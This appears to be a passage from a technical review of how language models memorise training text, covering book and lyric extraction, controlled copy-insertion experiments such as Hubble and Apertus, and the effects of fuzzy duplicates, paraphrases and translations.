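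Commercial systems have also reproduced most of a book. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

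These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most runs with other books yielded 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models continued its opening correctly.

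The developers of these four systems have not disclosed their training data, so nobody outside the companies can relate the percentages to how many copies of each book the data contained. The books with the highest percentages are all famous, which is consistent with an effect of repetition but does not show how large that effect is.

Song lyrics are easier to trace, because researchers have searched for them in open datasets. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched three collections of training text for exact runs of words from 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts. In one collection, a dataset for the later stages of training the open Olmo models, they found parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents. Runs of 25 words that also occur in the dataset cover 56.4% of the song's lyrics, and runs of five words cover 94.2%.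 The sources include a newspaper report on a flash mob, a file of Python code and a restaurant review that works the chorus into a passage about a sandwich.

A new song's lyrics can spread across the web within weeks. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all its lyrics in runs of 50 words, some of which appeared at least 10,000 times. Lyrics can also match data collected before the song came out if they quote older text. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, so about 20% of the song matches seven-word runs in a dataset that predates the song's release.

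Jha and colleagues then compared these counts with the probabilities that models assigned to each line. The extractable parts were often those with the most exact copies, such as choruses and famous quotations. They treat this overlap as a diagnostic and not as proof of cause. A chorus, for instance, repeats several times within each copy of a song, so counting documents understates how often the chorus appeared in training.

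### Whether the copies are the cause

Heavily repeated text tends to consist of licences, menus, templates and quotations, and some of it would be easy to predict even without copies. This can distort comparisons between more and less repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports an example from T5, a family of models that learn to fill in deleted tokens. On passages from C4, T5 correctly filled in at least 6.2% of those with 138 to 158 copies, but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196. The less repeated group consisted mostly of whitespace, which is easy to predict.

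Tests that ignore repeat counts also flag predictable text. *TildeOpen LLM* gave its model the first half of each of 965 training documents and flagged 51 continuations as suspiciously close to the original. Of these, 23 came from documents that pair a text with its translation and 13 were code. A model can partly work out a translation from the source text, so a close match is weaker evidence of memorisation in a translation than in ordinary prose.

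Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a way to filter out such cases without training new models. Let *p* be the prompt and *s* the continuation. They call the pair memorised only if both of these hold:

- P(*s* | *p*) > *m*, so the model is reasonably likely to produce the continuation after its own prompt.
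- P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*, so the continuation is much more likely after that prompt than after others.

To estimate P(*s*), they average the probability of the continuation over 5,000 random prompts from the training data. They set *n* separately for each model, using continuations known to be easy. "Saginaw Bay" has a ratio of only 2.9 after "and is a tributary to", compared with 1,560 for the model name of a Corsair power supply after its prompt.

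In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. The highest rate, 90%, was for four-token names, many of them names of countries, politicians and celebrities. Even among 50-token continuations from passages that occur only once in The Pile, about 40% failed.

Repetition can make a continuation fail the test, so these figures do not mean that most apparent memorisation is guesswork. If a sentence has thousands of copies in different contexts, a model may assign it a fairly high probability after many prompts. P(*s*) then rises and the ratio falls, even though the model learned the sentence from its copies. Tiwari and colleagues note that exposure raises both probabilities. Even the passages that occur once are unique only as a whole, and their second halves may occur elsewhere after a different beginning. The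 metric is therefore useful for finding continuations tied to one prompt, but it cannot separate easily predicted text from text learned through repetition.

Cooper and colleagues' comparison with unseen Wikipedia text suits that purpose better. It produced almost no word-for-word matches at 50 tokens, the length used in the GPT-Neo study, so predictability probably explains little of that study's results.

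In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) appear to challenge the role of repetition more directly. They tested about 10,000 sequences on the Pythia models, which were also trained on The Pile, and scored each output by how much of its wording matched the original. They used this score to split the sequences into memorised and non-memorised groups. For the largest model, the memorised group's average score rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the repeat count increased from 0 to 60.

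Comparing average scores within the memorised and non-memorised groups gives little evidence about whether repetition causes memorisation. The memorised group contains only sequences with high scores, so its average can barely rise. If extra copies cause a sequence to be memorised, it moves to the other group, and the comparison misses the change. The relevant figure would be the share of sequences in the memorised group at each repeat count.

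Zhang and colleagues also report that 79% of memorised sequences have low redundancy, meaning that few of their tokens are predictable from the others. This figure doesn't settle whether memorised text is simpler or denser than other text, because their printed formula gives higher values to text with more varied tokens, which is the opposite of redundancy. The formula can also only give values between 1 and 2, while the averages they report are above 4.

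### Near-copies missing from the counts

The repeat counts in the GPT-Neo and Kandpal studies include only exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov and colleagues found that The Pile, like SlimPajama, also contains many fuzzy duplicates.

These uncounted copies could bias the results in either direction. A passage recorded as having two copies may also have fifty near-copies, and if the model reproduces it, researchers will overestimate the effect of two copies. If passages with more exact copies also tend to have more near-copies, part of the rise in memorisation that researchers attribute to exact repetition comes from the near-copies. Which bias is larger depends on how near-copies are distributed across repeat counts, so a single correction factor would not remove the bias.

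In the GPT-Neo study, the model's output matched the expected continuation for 15.8% of passages with 100 copies. But 32.6% of the outputs for these passages, together with their prompts, occurred somewhere in the training data. So in about half of the cases where the model reproduced training text, it followed a different document that contained the same prompt, and the strict test counted these cases as failures.

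Kandpal and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of repetition when they compare the same texts at different points in training. In their smallest model, doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often the model generated training sequences, regardless of how many copies the dataset contained. Sequences with 10 copies, however, were generated about a thousand times as often as those with one, which is about an eightfold increase for each doubling. Part of this gap may exist because texts with ten copies differ in kind from texts with one, or have more near-copies. The comparison is only rough, since an extra epoch also repeats everything else in the dataset. For a cleaner test, researchers need to choose the text and decide how many copies of it go into the training data.

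## Experiments that insert exact copies into language-model training

Suppose researchers take several thousand short texts that a training set does not contain and let a random draw decide which ones to insert once, which 256 times and which not at all. Some texts will be easier to memorise than others, but the draw spreads them evenly over the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If the trained model retains more of the texts with 256 copies, the copies are the cause. The average effect of *k* copies is

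mean score of texts inserted *k* times − mean score of texts inserted 0 times

where the score can be any of the usual measures of memorisation.

Unlike measuring counterfactual memorisation, this method needs only one training run, because it compares texts within a single model. But it gives only a group average, which can hide a few texts that the model memorises unusually well.

Carlini and colleagues used an early version of the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They inserted canaries, artificial sequences in a fixed format, such as "The random number is" followed by random digits. Their measure, exposure, compares the model's loss on an inserted canary with its loss on other sequences in the same format (described in Arnold, 2025, *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*). Nobody can predict random digits, so an unusually low loss on the inserted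 ones is evidence of memorisation.

A random split between training and test documents can show the effect of including a document without a deliberate insertion experiment. The builders of The Pile split it this way, and *Statistically principled measurement of large language models by spiking the training data* (Wei, 2026) compares Pythia 6.9B's scores on the two sets. Each document's score depends on the 20% of tokens in its opening to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The average score was about the same for both sets, even in the parts of The Pile that the builders had included several times. Adding one document, with at most a few copies, therefore had little effect on the average score, and testing higher repeat counts requires deliberate insertion.

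### How the Hubble experiment works

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such experiment with a full range of controls, training a set of open models of the same name from scratch. The core set has eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that data, with and without the inserted texts. The smaller dataset is part of the larger one, and both come from a deduplicated collection of web pages.

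The inserted texts represent material that a developer might not want a model to memorise:

- Passages of 1,000 characters from popular and little-read books in Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain works, and from recent Wikipedia articles.
- Biographies, some from European court cases and some of invented people. The invented ones follow a template that gives a nationality, birthplace, university, birthdate, email address, occupation and identification code.
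- Chat logs, one sentence from each of many pairs of paraphrases, and items from benchmark test sets.

Within each kind of text, the researchers randomly assigned each text a repeat count of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, with fewer texts at the high counts. They left out a few of these counts for some of the smaller collections. The copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger.

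Wei and colleagues also tried to make sure that the training data contained only the planned number of copies of each text. They searched the web data for long exact matches with the inserted texts and deleted the 7,540 documents they found. For short test items, which would have matched too many unrelated documents, they dropped the item instead of the documents. The search could still have missed loosely reworded copies.

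The program inserted each copy between two documents in a training sequence of 2,048 tokens, with an end-of-text marker on either side. It never cut a copy in two, although it did cut ordinary documents, so the copies may have been slightly easier to learn than those documents.

Inserting all the texts into one model's training data saves computation, but one group of texts could in principle affect how well the model memorises another. To check, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1B models, inserting only the copyright material into the training data of one, only the privacy material into that of another, and only the test-set material into that of the third. These models behaved like the one that had received all three groups.

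### More data, larger models and the number of copies

The models trained on 500 billion tokens received the same inserted texts as those trained on 100 billion. On nearly every test, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in the models trained on the larger dataset. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller dataset and once every 2 billion in the larger.

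They conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the training set. The direction of the effect is clear, but two dataset sizes are too few to show that only the ratio matters. The longer run also had 238,500 parameter updates, compared with 48,000 in the shorter one, so the model had many more updates between and after the copies during which it could forget them.

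Larger models needed fewer copies. The table gives the AUC of a loss-based membership test for the two models trained on 500 billion tokens that included the inserted texts. The non-members are texts from the same source that were never inserted.

| Copies | Little-read books, 1B | Little-read books, 8B | Invented biographies, 1B | Invented biographies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
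| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the book passages, the 8B model reached a score of 0.73 with 16 copies, while the 1B model needed 64. The difference was also about fourfold for the biographies. On the same groups of texts, the test gave scores between 0.48 and 0.55 for an 8B model trained without insertions, so the 0.54 for a single copy is close to what chance would produce. Dilution also has limits, since the test identified texts with 64 copies almost perfectly in the 8B model even after 500 billion tokens.

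The number of copies at which memorisation seems to begin depends on the measure. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies had a measurably lower loss than unseen passages. But when Wei and colleagues supplied the first 50 tokens of a passage and tested whether the model reproduced the next 100 exactly, passages differed from unseen ones only at 16 copies. On the paraphrase pairs, the models began to favour the inserted wording over its equivalent at about four copies.

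Hubble also helps to explain why models reproduce famous books so readily. Wei and colleagues expected passages from popular Gutenberg books (over 5,000 downloads) to be easier to memorise than passages from little-read ones (under 100), because web pages discuss popular books more often. They inserted both sets of passages with the same range of repeat counts and removed long matches from the rest of the data. The 1B model showed no noticeable difference between the two sets, and the 8B model showed only a slight one. This suggests that when a model reproduces *Harry Potter*, extra copies of the book's text matter much more than discussion of it, although discussion might help models far larger than 8B to memorise more.

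### What an attacker can recover from a biography

Wei and colleagues varied how much the attacker already knew about the invented biographies. In the easiest case the attacker had the whole biography except one detail, and in the hardest only the person's name. In most of these tests the model chose the missing detail from ten candidates, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

With 16 copies, an attacker who already had most of the biography could recover the missing detail from the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens with nearly 100% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only the name. Wei and colleagues call the name-only attack the strong one because it needs the least information, so the near-perfect result came from their weakest attacks. The success rate also fell when the model had to write the answer instead of choosing it.

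The model recovered some details more easily than others. When the prompt contained only the name and nationality, it chose the right occupation less than half the time, even at repeat counts where it got most other details right almost every time. It could generate the identification code, which came last in the biography, when given all the preceding text. Given only the name, it continued with a generic statement and never produced the code, because it had stored the code in a form that depended on the surrounding text. By contrast, an 8B model trained on paraphrased biographies did better on name-only questions at high repeat counts.

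The chat-log results also depended on the prompt. Each log came with a username, and the researchers had a separate description of the speaker that never appeared in training. When given the username, the models picked the right description from ten about as often as they would by chance. When given the description, the 8B model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies.

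### Early and late copies

Six more Hubble models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, received all their copies in one half or one quarter of the run. When the copies came only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they came only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model that had received the same copies throughout. Wei and colleagues also tested the models every 2,000 updates and found that scores for texts with 256 copies rose while copies were being inserted, peaked after the last one and then fell.

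The first and last quarters can be compared fairly because both contain the same texts at the same density. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, fell to a tenth of its peak over the run, so late copies changed the parameters less at the time. Even so, the model retained more of them. The comparison with copies spread throughout training is less fair, because packing the copies into one quarter also puts them four times closer together.

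Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. This helps only if the developer knows which data are sensitive, and in that case leaving them out is often simpler.

Results from Apertus, an open model suite from Swiss research institutions, appear to show the opposite. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, inserted long extracts from Gutenberg books between 1 and 128 times. One set went into the first 9 trillion tokens of the 70B model's training and another into the next 3 trillion; the last 3 trillion contained none. Among the sequences the model reproduced best, those from the earlier set matched the originals more closely. The authors call this a "potential primacy effect".

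They measured reproduction with Rouge-L. This score is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated book extracts score about 0.18 and a perfect copy scores 1. On this measure, the models hardly memorised the inserted books. The 70B model averaged 0.178 on extracts it had never seen and 0.188 on extracts inserted 128 times.

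One likely reason is that the developers trained Apertus with a version of Goldfish loss, which excludes about one token in 50 from the loss. A hash of the 50 preceding tokens determines which tokens are excluded, so they are always the same in exact copies of a passage. The model is never trained to predict those tokens in that passage, so it soon makes errors when reproducing the text.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect timing.

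| | Hubble timing models | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 8 billion and 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 15 trillion |
| Early and late texts | The same texts, in separate models | Different texts, in the same model |
| Latest copies | Up to the end of training | 3 trillion tokens before the end |
| Loss | All tokens | About 2% of tokens left out |
| Timing effect appears in | The average over inserted texts | The top 5% of sequences |

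Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that the two sets of books may differ in complexity. The later set also has only 167 sequences at each repeat count, compared with 500 in the earlier set. If the top 5% is taken from each repeat count separately, the later figure is based on about eight sequences.

The sequences that the model reproduced best also had copies that the experiment did not control. All 22 sequences with a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which occur many times in the web data. A web copy with different line breaks has a different hash, so the loss on that copy includes tokens that are left out of the loss on the inserted copy. The timing of the inserted copies may have made little difference for these texts.

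The number of copies the 70B model was trained on may also differ from the planned number, because the model did not go through all the data available at each stage. It used 3 trillion of the roughly 9.3 trillion tokens in the stage with the later books. If the books came up at the same rate as everything else, the model was trained on only about a third of the planned later copies. The two earlier stages both included the first set, and by the same calculation the model would have been trained on roughly the planned number of those copies.

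Hubble therefore provides much better evidence on timing, and Wei and colleagues cite earlier work that also found text from the end of training easier to extract. Apertus does not test Hubble's most striking case, in which copies are inserted in the last quarter of training and no further training follows. But the models Hubble used to test timing are small, and larger ones may forget more slowly.

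### Position in the context window

A copy's effect also depends on where it falls in the context window, the stretch of tokens a model processes at once. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2% of them from Gutenberg books. For each repeat count from 1 to 128, they inserted 500 extracts that each filled the 8,192-token window.

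These models, trained with the ordinary loss, memorised a great deal. Given the first 50 tokens, the 8B model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 extracts with 128 copies, and for 46 of those with 32 copies. No model reproduced even 50 tokens exactly from extracts with fewer than eight copies. The contrast with Apertus is consistent with Goldfish loss strongly reducing memorisation, but Apertus also trained on about 180 times as much data, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

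Xu and colleagues skipped between 0 and 2,048 tokens of the extract before taking a prompt. Recall was highest when the prompt came from the very beginning and dropped sharply when it started further in. At the beginning, short prompts worked better than long ones, at least in the two smaller models. Further in, longer prompts helped but never made up the whole loss. The GPT-Neo study found that longer prompts extract more text, but these results suggest that the effect depends on where the prompt comes from.

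Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to the first tokens in the window, which the model uses as a cue for the rest. Every extract began with a special start-of-document marker, which could itself have been the cue. When they retrained the 1B model so that it could not use the marker, recall from the beginning of the extracts hardly changed, so the opening words were enough to cue the rest.

They then replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each extract with text from other books, so that the repeated part began almost halfway through the window. The table shows the average Rouge-L score when the model was given the first 500 tokens of the repeated text and had to generate the next 500.

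| Copies | 1B, original | 1B, after replacement | 8B, original | 8B, after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.178 | 0.185 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.191 | 0.179 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.182 | 0.888 | 0.184 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.181 | 0.965 | 0.181 |

The models still retained something after the replacement, which Xu and colleagues propose as a simple way to prevent memorisation. They report that the 8B model's perplexity on the text fell from 82 with one copy to 3.6 with 128. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The model could no longer recite the text from this prompt, but it had become far better at predicting it. A membership test based on loss would probably detect these copies easily, and a prompt placed deeper in the window might extract more.

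The replacement also changed two things at once, moving the repeated text and putting unrelated text in front of it. Hubble suggests that distance from the start of the window is not decisive by itself. It inserted copies into random gaps between documents, so many began well inside the window, and the models still learned to reproduce them. Hubble put an end-of-text marker before each copy, whereas Xu and colleagues put nothing between the replacement and the repeated text. The start of a document may therefore work as a cue wherever it falls in the window.

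How much a model memorises depends on training settings as well as the number of exact copies. In the 1B model, using more tokens for each parameter update increased recall of heavily repeated text, by up to 0.15 in Rouge-L between the smallest and largest settings.

### Text seen only once

A single copy had almost no effect on average in Hubble or in the comparison of Pythia's training and test documents. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, argue that there are exceptions. They followed text from early in the training of two existing models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, rather than inserting any. They chose complex sequences, meaning those that a standard compression program could shrink by less than 20%, and tried to exclude any that occurred more than once.

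At a series of training checkpoints, they gave the model 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the token edits between its continuation and the true next 64 tokens. For most sequences, the continuation was never close. For memorised sequences, the distance rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend, so the model seemed to recover a sequence about as often as it lost one.

Duan and colleagues call a sequence latent if the model fails to reproduce it at one point but reproduces it later without seeing it again. They added a little random noise to all the parameters of Pythia 1B, 200 times, and kept the best continuation. The noise made the model reproduce many latent sequences, but not sequences it had never seen or had seen without memorising, so the gain did not come merely from having 200 attempts. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the latent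 sequences either. The latent sequences already had a much lower loss than the others, so a developer could detect them without adding noise.

There is good evidence that the model retained these sequences, but only weak evidence that it saw them just once. The search for repeats excluded only sequences that shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with another example, so it would miss a near-copy with an edit every 20 tokens. Two of the printed examples probably exist in many slightly different versions. One is an automatic message that directs Spanish speakers to another Ubuntu chat channel, and the other is a blog's disclaimer about product claims.

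Complexity by itself seems to make memorisation less likely. Duan and colleagues found that simpler text needed fewer repeats to be memorised. Arnold, who measured complexity by how many dimensions a text's embeddings occupy, reports a similar pattern in the GPT-Neo models. Among passages with fewer than ten copies, the models reproduced complex ones less often. Between 100 and 1,000 copies, complexity made almost no difference. Neither study inserted text at random, and simple text is also easier to guess without having memorised it.

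Hubble's averages do not rule out rare exceptions. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 single-copy texts in each group, which is enough to measure an average effect but would probably miss one that occurs in one text in 100,000. Finding such cases would require randomly inserting a much larger number of complex texts, each once and with no near-copies elsewhere in the data.

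## Experiments with near-copies, paraphrases and translations

Hubble's repeat counts refer to identical copies, so they don't show how much a version with ten changed words adds to memorisation of the original. Much of the repetition on the web is of this less exact kind. Shilov and colleagues measured its effect by inserting altered copies of a text into training data and working out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

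### What one fuzzy duplicate is worth

The experiment used 200 canaries of 100 tokens each. The language model Llama 2 7B generated them, so they read like ordinary text. The researchers chose 100 at random and inserted each one, along with nine fuzzy duplicates of it, into its own public-domain book. They left the other 100 out of the data. They then trained an existing model for one more epoch on the 100 books (8.8 million tokens), a step known as continued pretraining, and ran a membership test on the 200 original canaries. Each training run took about two hours on one GPU, so they could try many kinds of alteration.

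To express the result as a number of copies, they repeated the training with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 exact copies of each canary and recorded the AUC each time. They then looked up how many exact copies, ν, gave the same AUC as the fuzzy duplicates, interpolating between whole numbers. The exact duplicate equivalent of one fuzzy duplicate is

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

The formula subtracts one from each number because one of the ten versions is always the canary itself. ρ is 1 if a fuzzy duplicate has as much effect as an exact copy, and 0 if it has no effect.

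In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, the training data contained one exact copy of a canary and nine fuzzy duplicates, each with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced. The AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies, so the nine fuzzy duplicates counted as 5.36 exact copies, and ρ was 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60. The average over five runs with different canaries was 0.65. At that average, two fuzzy duplicates count as 1.3 exact copies, so adding them should increase memorisation slightly more than adding one exact copy. This assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the number of fuzzy duplicates, but the experiments always used nine alongside one exact copy.

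The table gives the averages for GPT-Neo 1.3B. The top row is equivalent to ten exact copies and the bottom row to one.

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | AUC | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

The AUC alone understates the effect of the changes. Replacing 10 tokens lowers it by only 0.04, but that is equivalent to losing about three of the ten copies, because the AUC barely changes with the number of exact copies in that range.

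Three other models, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, gave similar results. Across all four models, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 with 10% of the tokens replaced and between 0.13 and 0.19 with 50% replaced. A fuzzy duplicate's contribution fell gradually as more tokens were replaced. The learning rate and the choice of membership test had little effect on ρ, even where they changed the AUC.

Fuzzy duplicates also made the canaries easier to extract. The researchers gave GPT-Neo 2.7B the first 50 tokens of each canary and measured how similar its continuation was to the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.11 after training on one exact copy and 0.34 after ten. With one exact copy and nine versions that each had 10 tokens replaced, it was 0.20, so the fuzzy duplicates produced about 40% of the gain from nine more exact copies. This is compatible with a higher ρ, because extraction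 can rise steeply with the number of copies. Even with ten exact copies, the model reproduced only 5 of the 100 canaries word for word.

### Inserted, missing and reordered tokens

A near-copy can also contain extra text. Shilov and colleagues cut each canary into 20-token pieces and inserted random tokens between them. With one random token in each gap, ρ was 0.83, and with ten it was 0.70. When they instead scattered the pieces through the training data, ρ was 0.48, so a little over half of the effect came from learning the pieces individually and the rest required them to be close together. Even when a random token followed every token of the canary, ρ was 0.21.

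The researchers suggest that the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences a prediction, learns to give the random tokens little weight. They present this as an untested hypothesis.

Changing the order of the tokens lowered ρ further. Reversing the relative order of just 10% of all token pairs reduced it to about 0.53. More thorough shuffling had surprisingly little further effect. When the researchers rearranged 10-token pieces so that half of all token pairs were in the wrong order, about as many as in a random arrangement, ρ was still 0.44. Scattering the same pieces through the data gave 0.31. The model thus retained some information about which pieces belonged together, even when their order carried almost no information.

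Removing tokens had the least effect at the beginning or end of a canary, where it leaves one long run intact. Removing 20 tokens at regular intervals left no run longer than about four tokens in common with the original, but ρ was still 0.38.

Near-copies from real data had comparable effects. The researchers ran the same experiment on 50 widely repeated passages from the SlimPajama dataset and their real fuzzy duplicates. The value of ρ was 0.71 for copies within 10 token edits of the original, 0.67 for those 21 to 30 edits away and 0.32 for those 41 to 50 edits away. The 0.67 is well above the 0.40 for artificial copies with 25 replaced tokens, possibly because changes in real text cluster in names, dates or a rewritten sentence and leave longer runs intact. But 50 passages is a small sample, and some of them may already have been in GPT-Neo's original training data.

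The copies were close together in all these experiments. Ten versions in 8.8 million tokens is one every 880,000 tokens, while the most repeated texts in the smaller Hubble dataset appeared about once every 390 million. The value of ρ could be different when a model has much longer to forget one version before training on the next.

### Shared wording or shared meaning

Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mainly on shared tokens and much less on shared meaning. They tested this partly by varying the replacement tokens. In the experiments above, they picked each replacement at random from 10 plausible tokens proposed by a second language model, RoBERTa. When they picked from RoBERTa's entire vocabulary of 50,265 tokens instead, the result was often nonsense, but with 10 tokens replaced, ρ fell only from 0.65 to 0.54. Replacing 15 tokens with plausible ones lowered ρ slightly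 more, to 0.52.

This comparison tests fluency at least as much as meaning. For example, "seven" is a plausible replacement for "six" in "leaves at six each morning", and it keeps the sentence fluent but changes the departure time.

Paraphrases are a more direct test. The researchers asked three language models to reword each canary in nine ways and used the paraphrases as fuzzy duplicates. The table compares these paraphrases with copies in which random tokens replaced part of the text. A 100-token canary contains 97 overlapping runs of four tokens.

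| Altered version | Four-token runs shared with the canary | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |
| 25 tokens replaced at random | 32.8 | 0.29 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 41.8 | 0.34 |

Paraphrases contributed more to memorisation the more wording they shared with the canary, and a good paraphrase contributed no more than a copy with a fifth of its tokens replaced by random ones. This supports the researchers' conclusion, but shared wording may not explain everything. GPT-4o's paraphrases had a higher ρ than the copies with 25 random tokens, even though they had fewer runs in common with the canaries. Shared meaning could explain the difference, but so could the wide variation among the paraphrases, since a few almost exact copies would raise the average. Shilov and colleagues do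 not rule out some effect of meaning, and they note that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

Kazdan and colleagues present evidence that meaning matters more as models become more capable. They compared the gradients of documents, which are lists of numbers, one for each model parameter, that determine how training on a document would change the parameters. Two documents whose gradients point in the same direction would change the model in the same way.

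One experiment used 1,000 educational web pages and several altered versions of each: translations into Chinese, French and German, a version with about 5% of the words missing, one with about 5% of the characters replaced, and one with every other letter capitalised. For a range of models, it measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each page and its altered versions, with pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

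In weaker models, the gradients of several altered versions were no closer to the original's than the gradient of an unrelated page was. Language and capitalisation affected the gradient more than content did. In more capable models, the gradients of all the altered versions, including the translations, were consistently closer to the original's than those of unrelated pages. The similarity increased during training, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps.

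A simple approximation connects gradients to memorisation. If a model takes one small training step on document *x*′ with learning rate η, its loss on document *x* changes by about

−η · *g*(*x*) · *g*(*x*′)

where *g*(*x*) and *g*(*x*′) are the two gradients. If *x*′ is a translation of *x* and the gradients are similar, training on the translation also reduces the loss on the original. For gradients of equal length, the reduction is the cosine similarity multiplied by the reduction from an exact copy. A similarity of 0.3 would give 30% of the effect, at least for that one step.

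Kazdan and colleagues' claim that semantic duplicates "operate increasingly like exact duplicates" goes further than their evidence. The gradients of semantic duplicates can be much more alike than those of unrelated pages and still be far from identical. The researchers did not train a model on translations to see what it retained. Their training experiments concern the loss from limited unique data, and used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute because the researchers could not afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates.

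Their theory does suggest how the two findings could fit together. It divides the gradient of a document into three parts:

*g*(*x*) = μ + δ + ξ

Here μ is common to all documents, δ is common to all versions with the same meaning, and ξ is specific to one wording. An exact copy repeats all three parts, while a translation repeats only μ and δ. As a model becomes more capable, δ grows relative to ξ, so a translation's effect gets closer to that of an exact copy. But word-for-word recall presumably depends heavily on ξ, which a translation does not reinforce.

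### A string, a training signal and a fact

Wei and colleagues added a third kind of measurement by testing whether the paraphrase models in Hubble could recall facts. The language model GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each invented biography once per repeat, so a biography with a repeat count of 256 appeared in 256 different wordings. A program rejected any version that left out one of the person's details. The researchers then trained a 1B and an 8B model on 100 billion tokens that included these versions in place of the exact copies.

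When the prompt contained the whole original biography except for one detail, the 8B model trained on exact copies chose the right detail 100% of the time at best, and the paraphrase model 89%. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the 8B paraphrase model did better at high repeat counts. A model trained on one fixed wording can retrieve a detail from the words around it, but a prompt with only the name lacks most of those words. The name and the detail are among the few things that stay the same across paraphrases, so training on paraphrases strengthens the connection between them.

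The advantage depended on model size and on the form of the question. The 1B paraphrase model could not produce the details when it had to write them out. Wei and colleagues also paraphrased items from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but both paraphrase models answered the original questions no better than chance. This is weak evidence about paraphrasing, however, because even an ordinary Hubble 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

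The three studies mostly measured different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Retention of an exact string | Paraphrases count for 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Similarity of the training signal | Translations become more like the original in more capable models |
| Wei and colleagues | Recall of a fact from a name | At high repeat counts, paraphrases work better than exact copies in the 8B model |

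The first and last rows are consistent, because a model can learn where someone went to university from 64 rewordings without being able to recite any of them. The Hubble result doesn't isolate the effect of meaning, since every paraphrase had to contain the name and the details. It fits the view that training reinforces whatever stays constant across the copies, whether that is a whole passage or only a name and a date.

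The first two rows could still conflict. If gradients for translations become very similar in large models, the approximation above implies that training on a translation should noticeably reduce the loss on the original wording, and the ρ of a translation should rise with model size. Shilov and colleagues found no such rise for replaced tokens. ρ was similar in the 1.3B and 2.7B versions of GPT-Neo and slightly higher in the 125M version. But these models are small, and replacing tokens differs from translating. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure ρ for translations and paraphrases in much larger models, which none of the three studies did.

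### Completing a text that is no longer in the data

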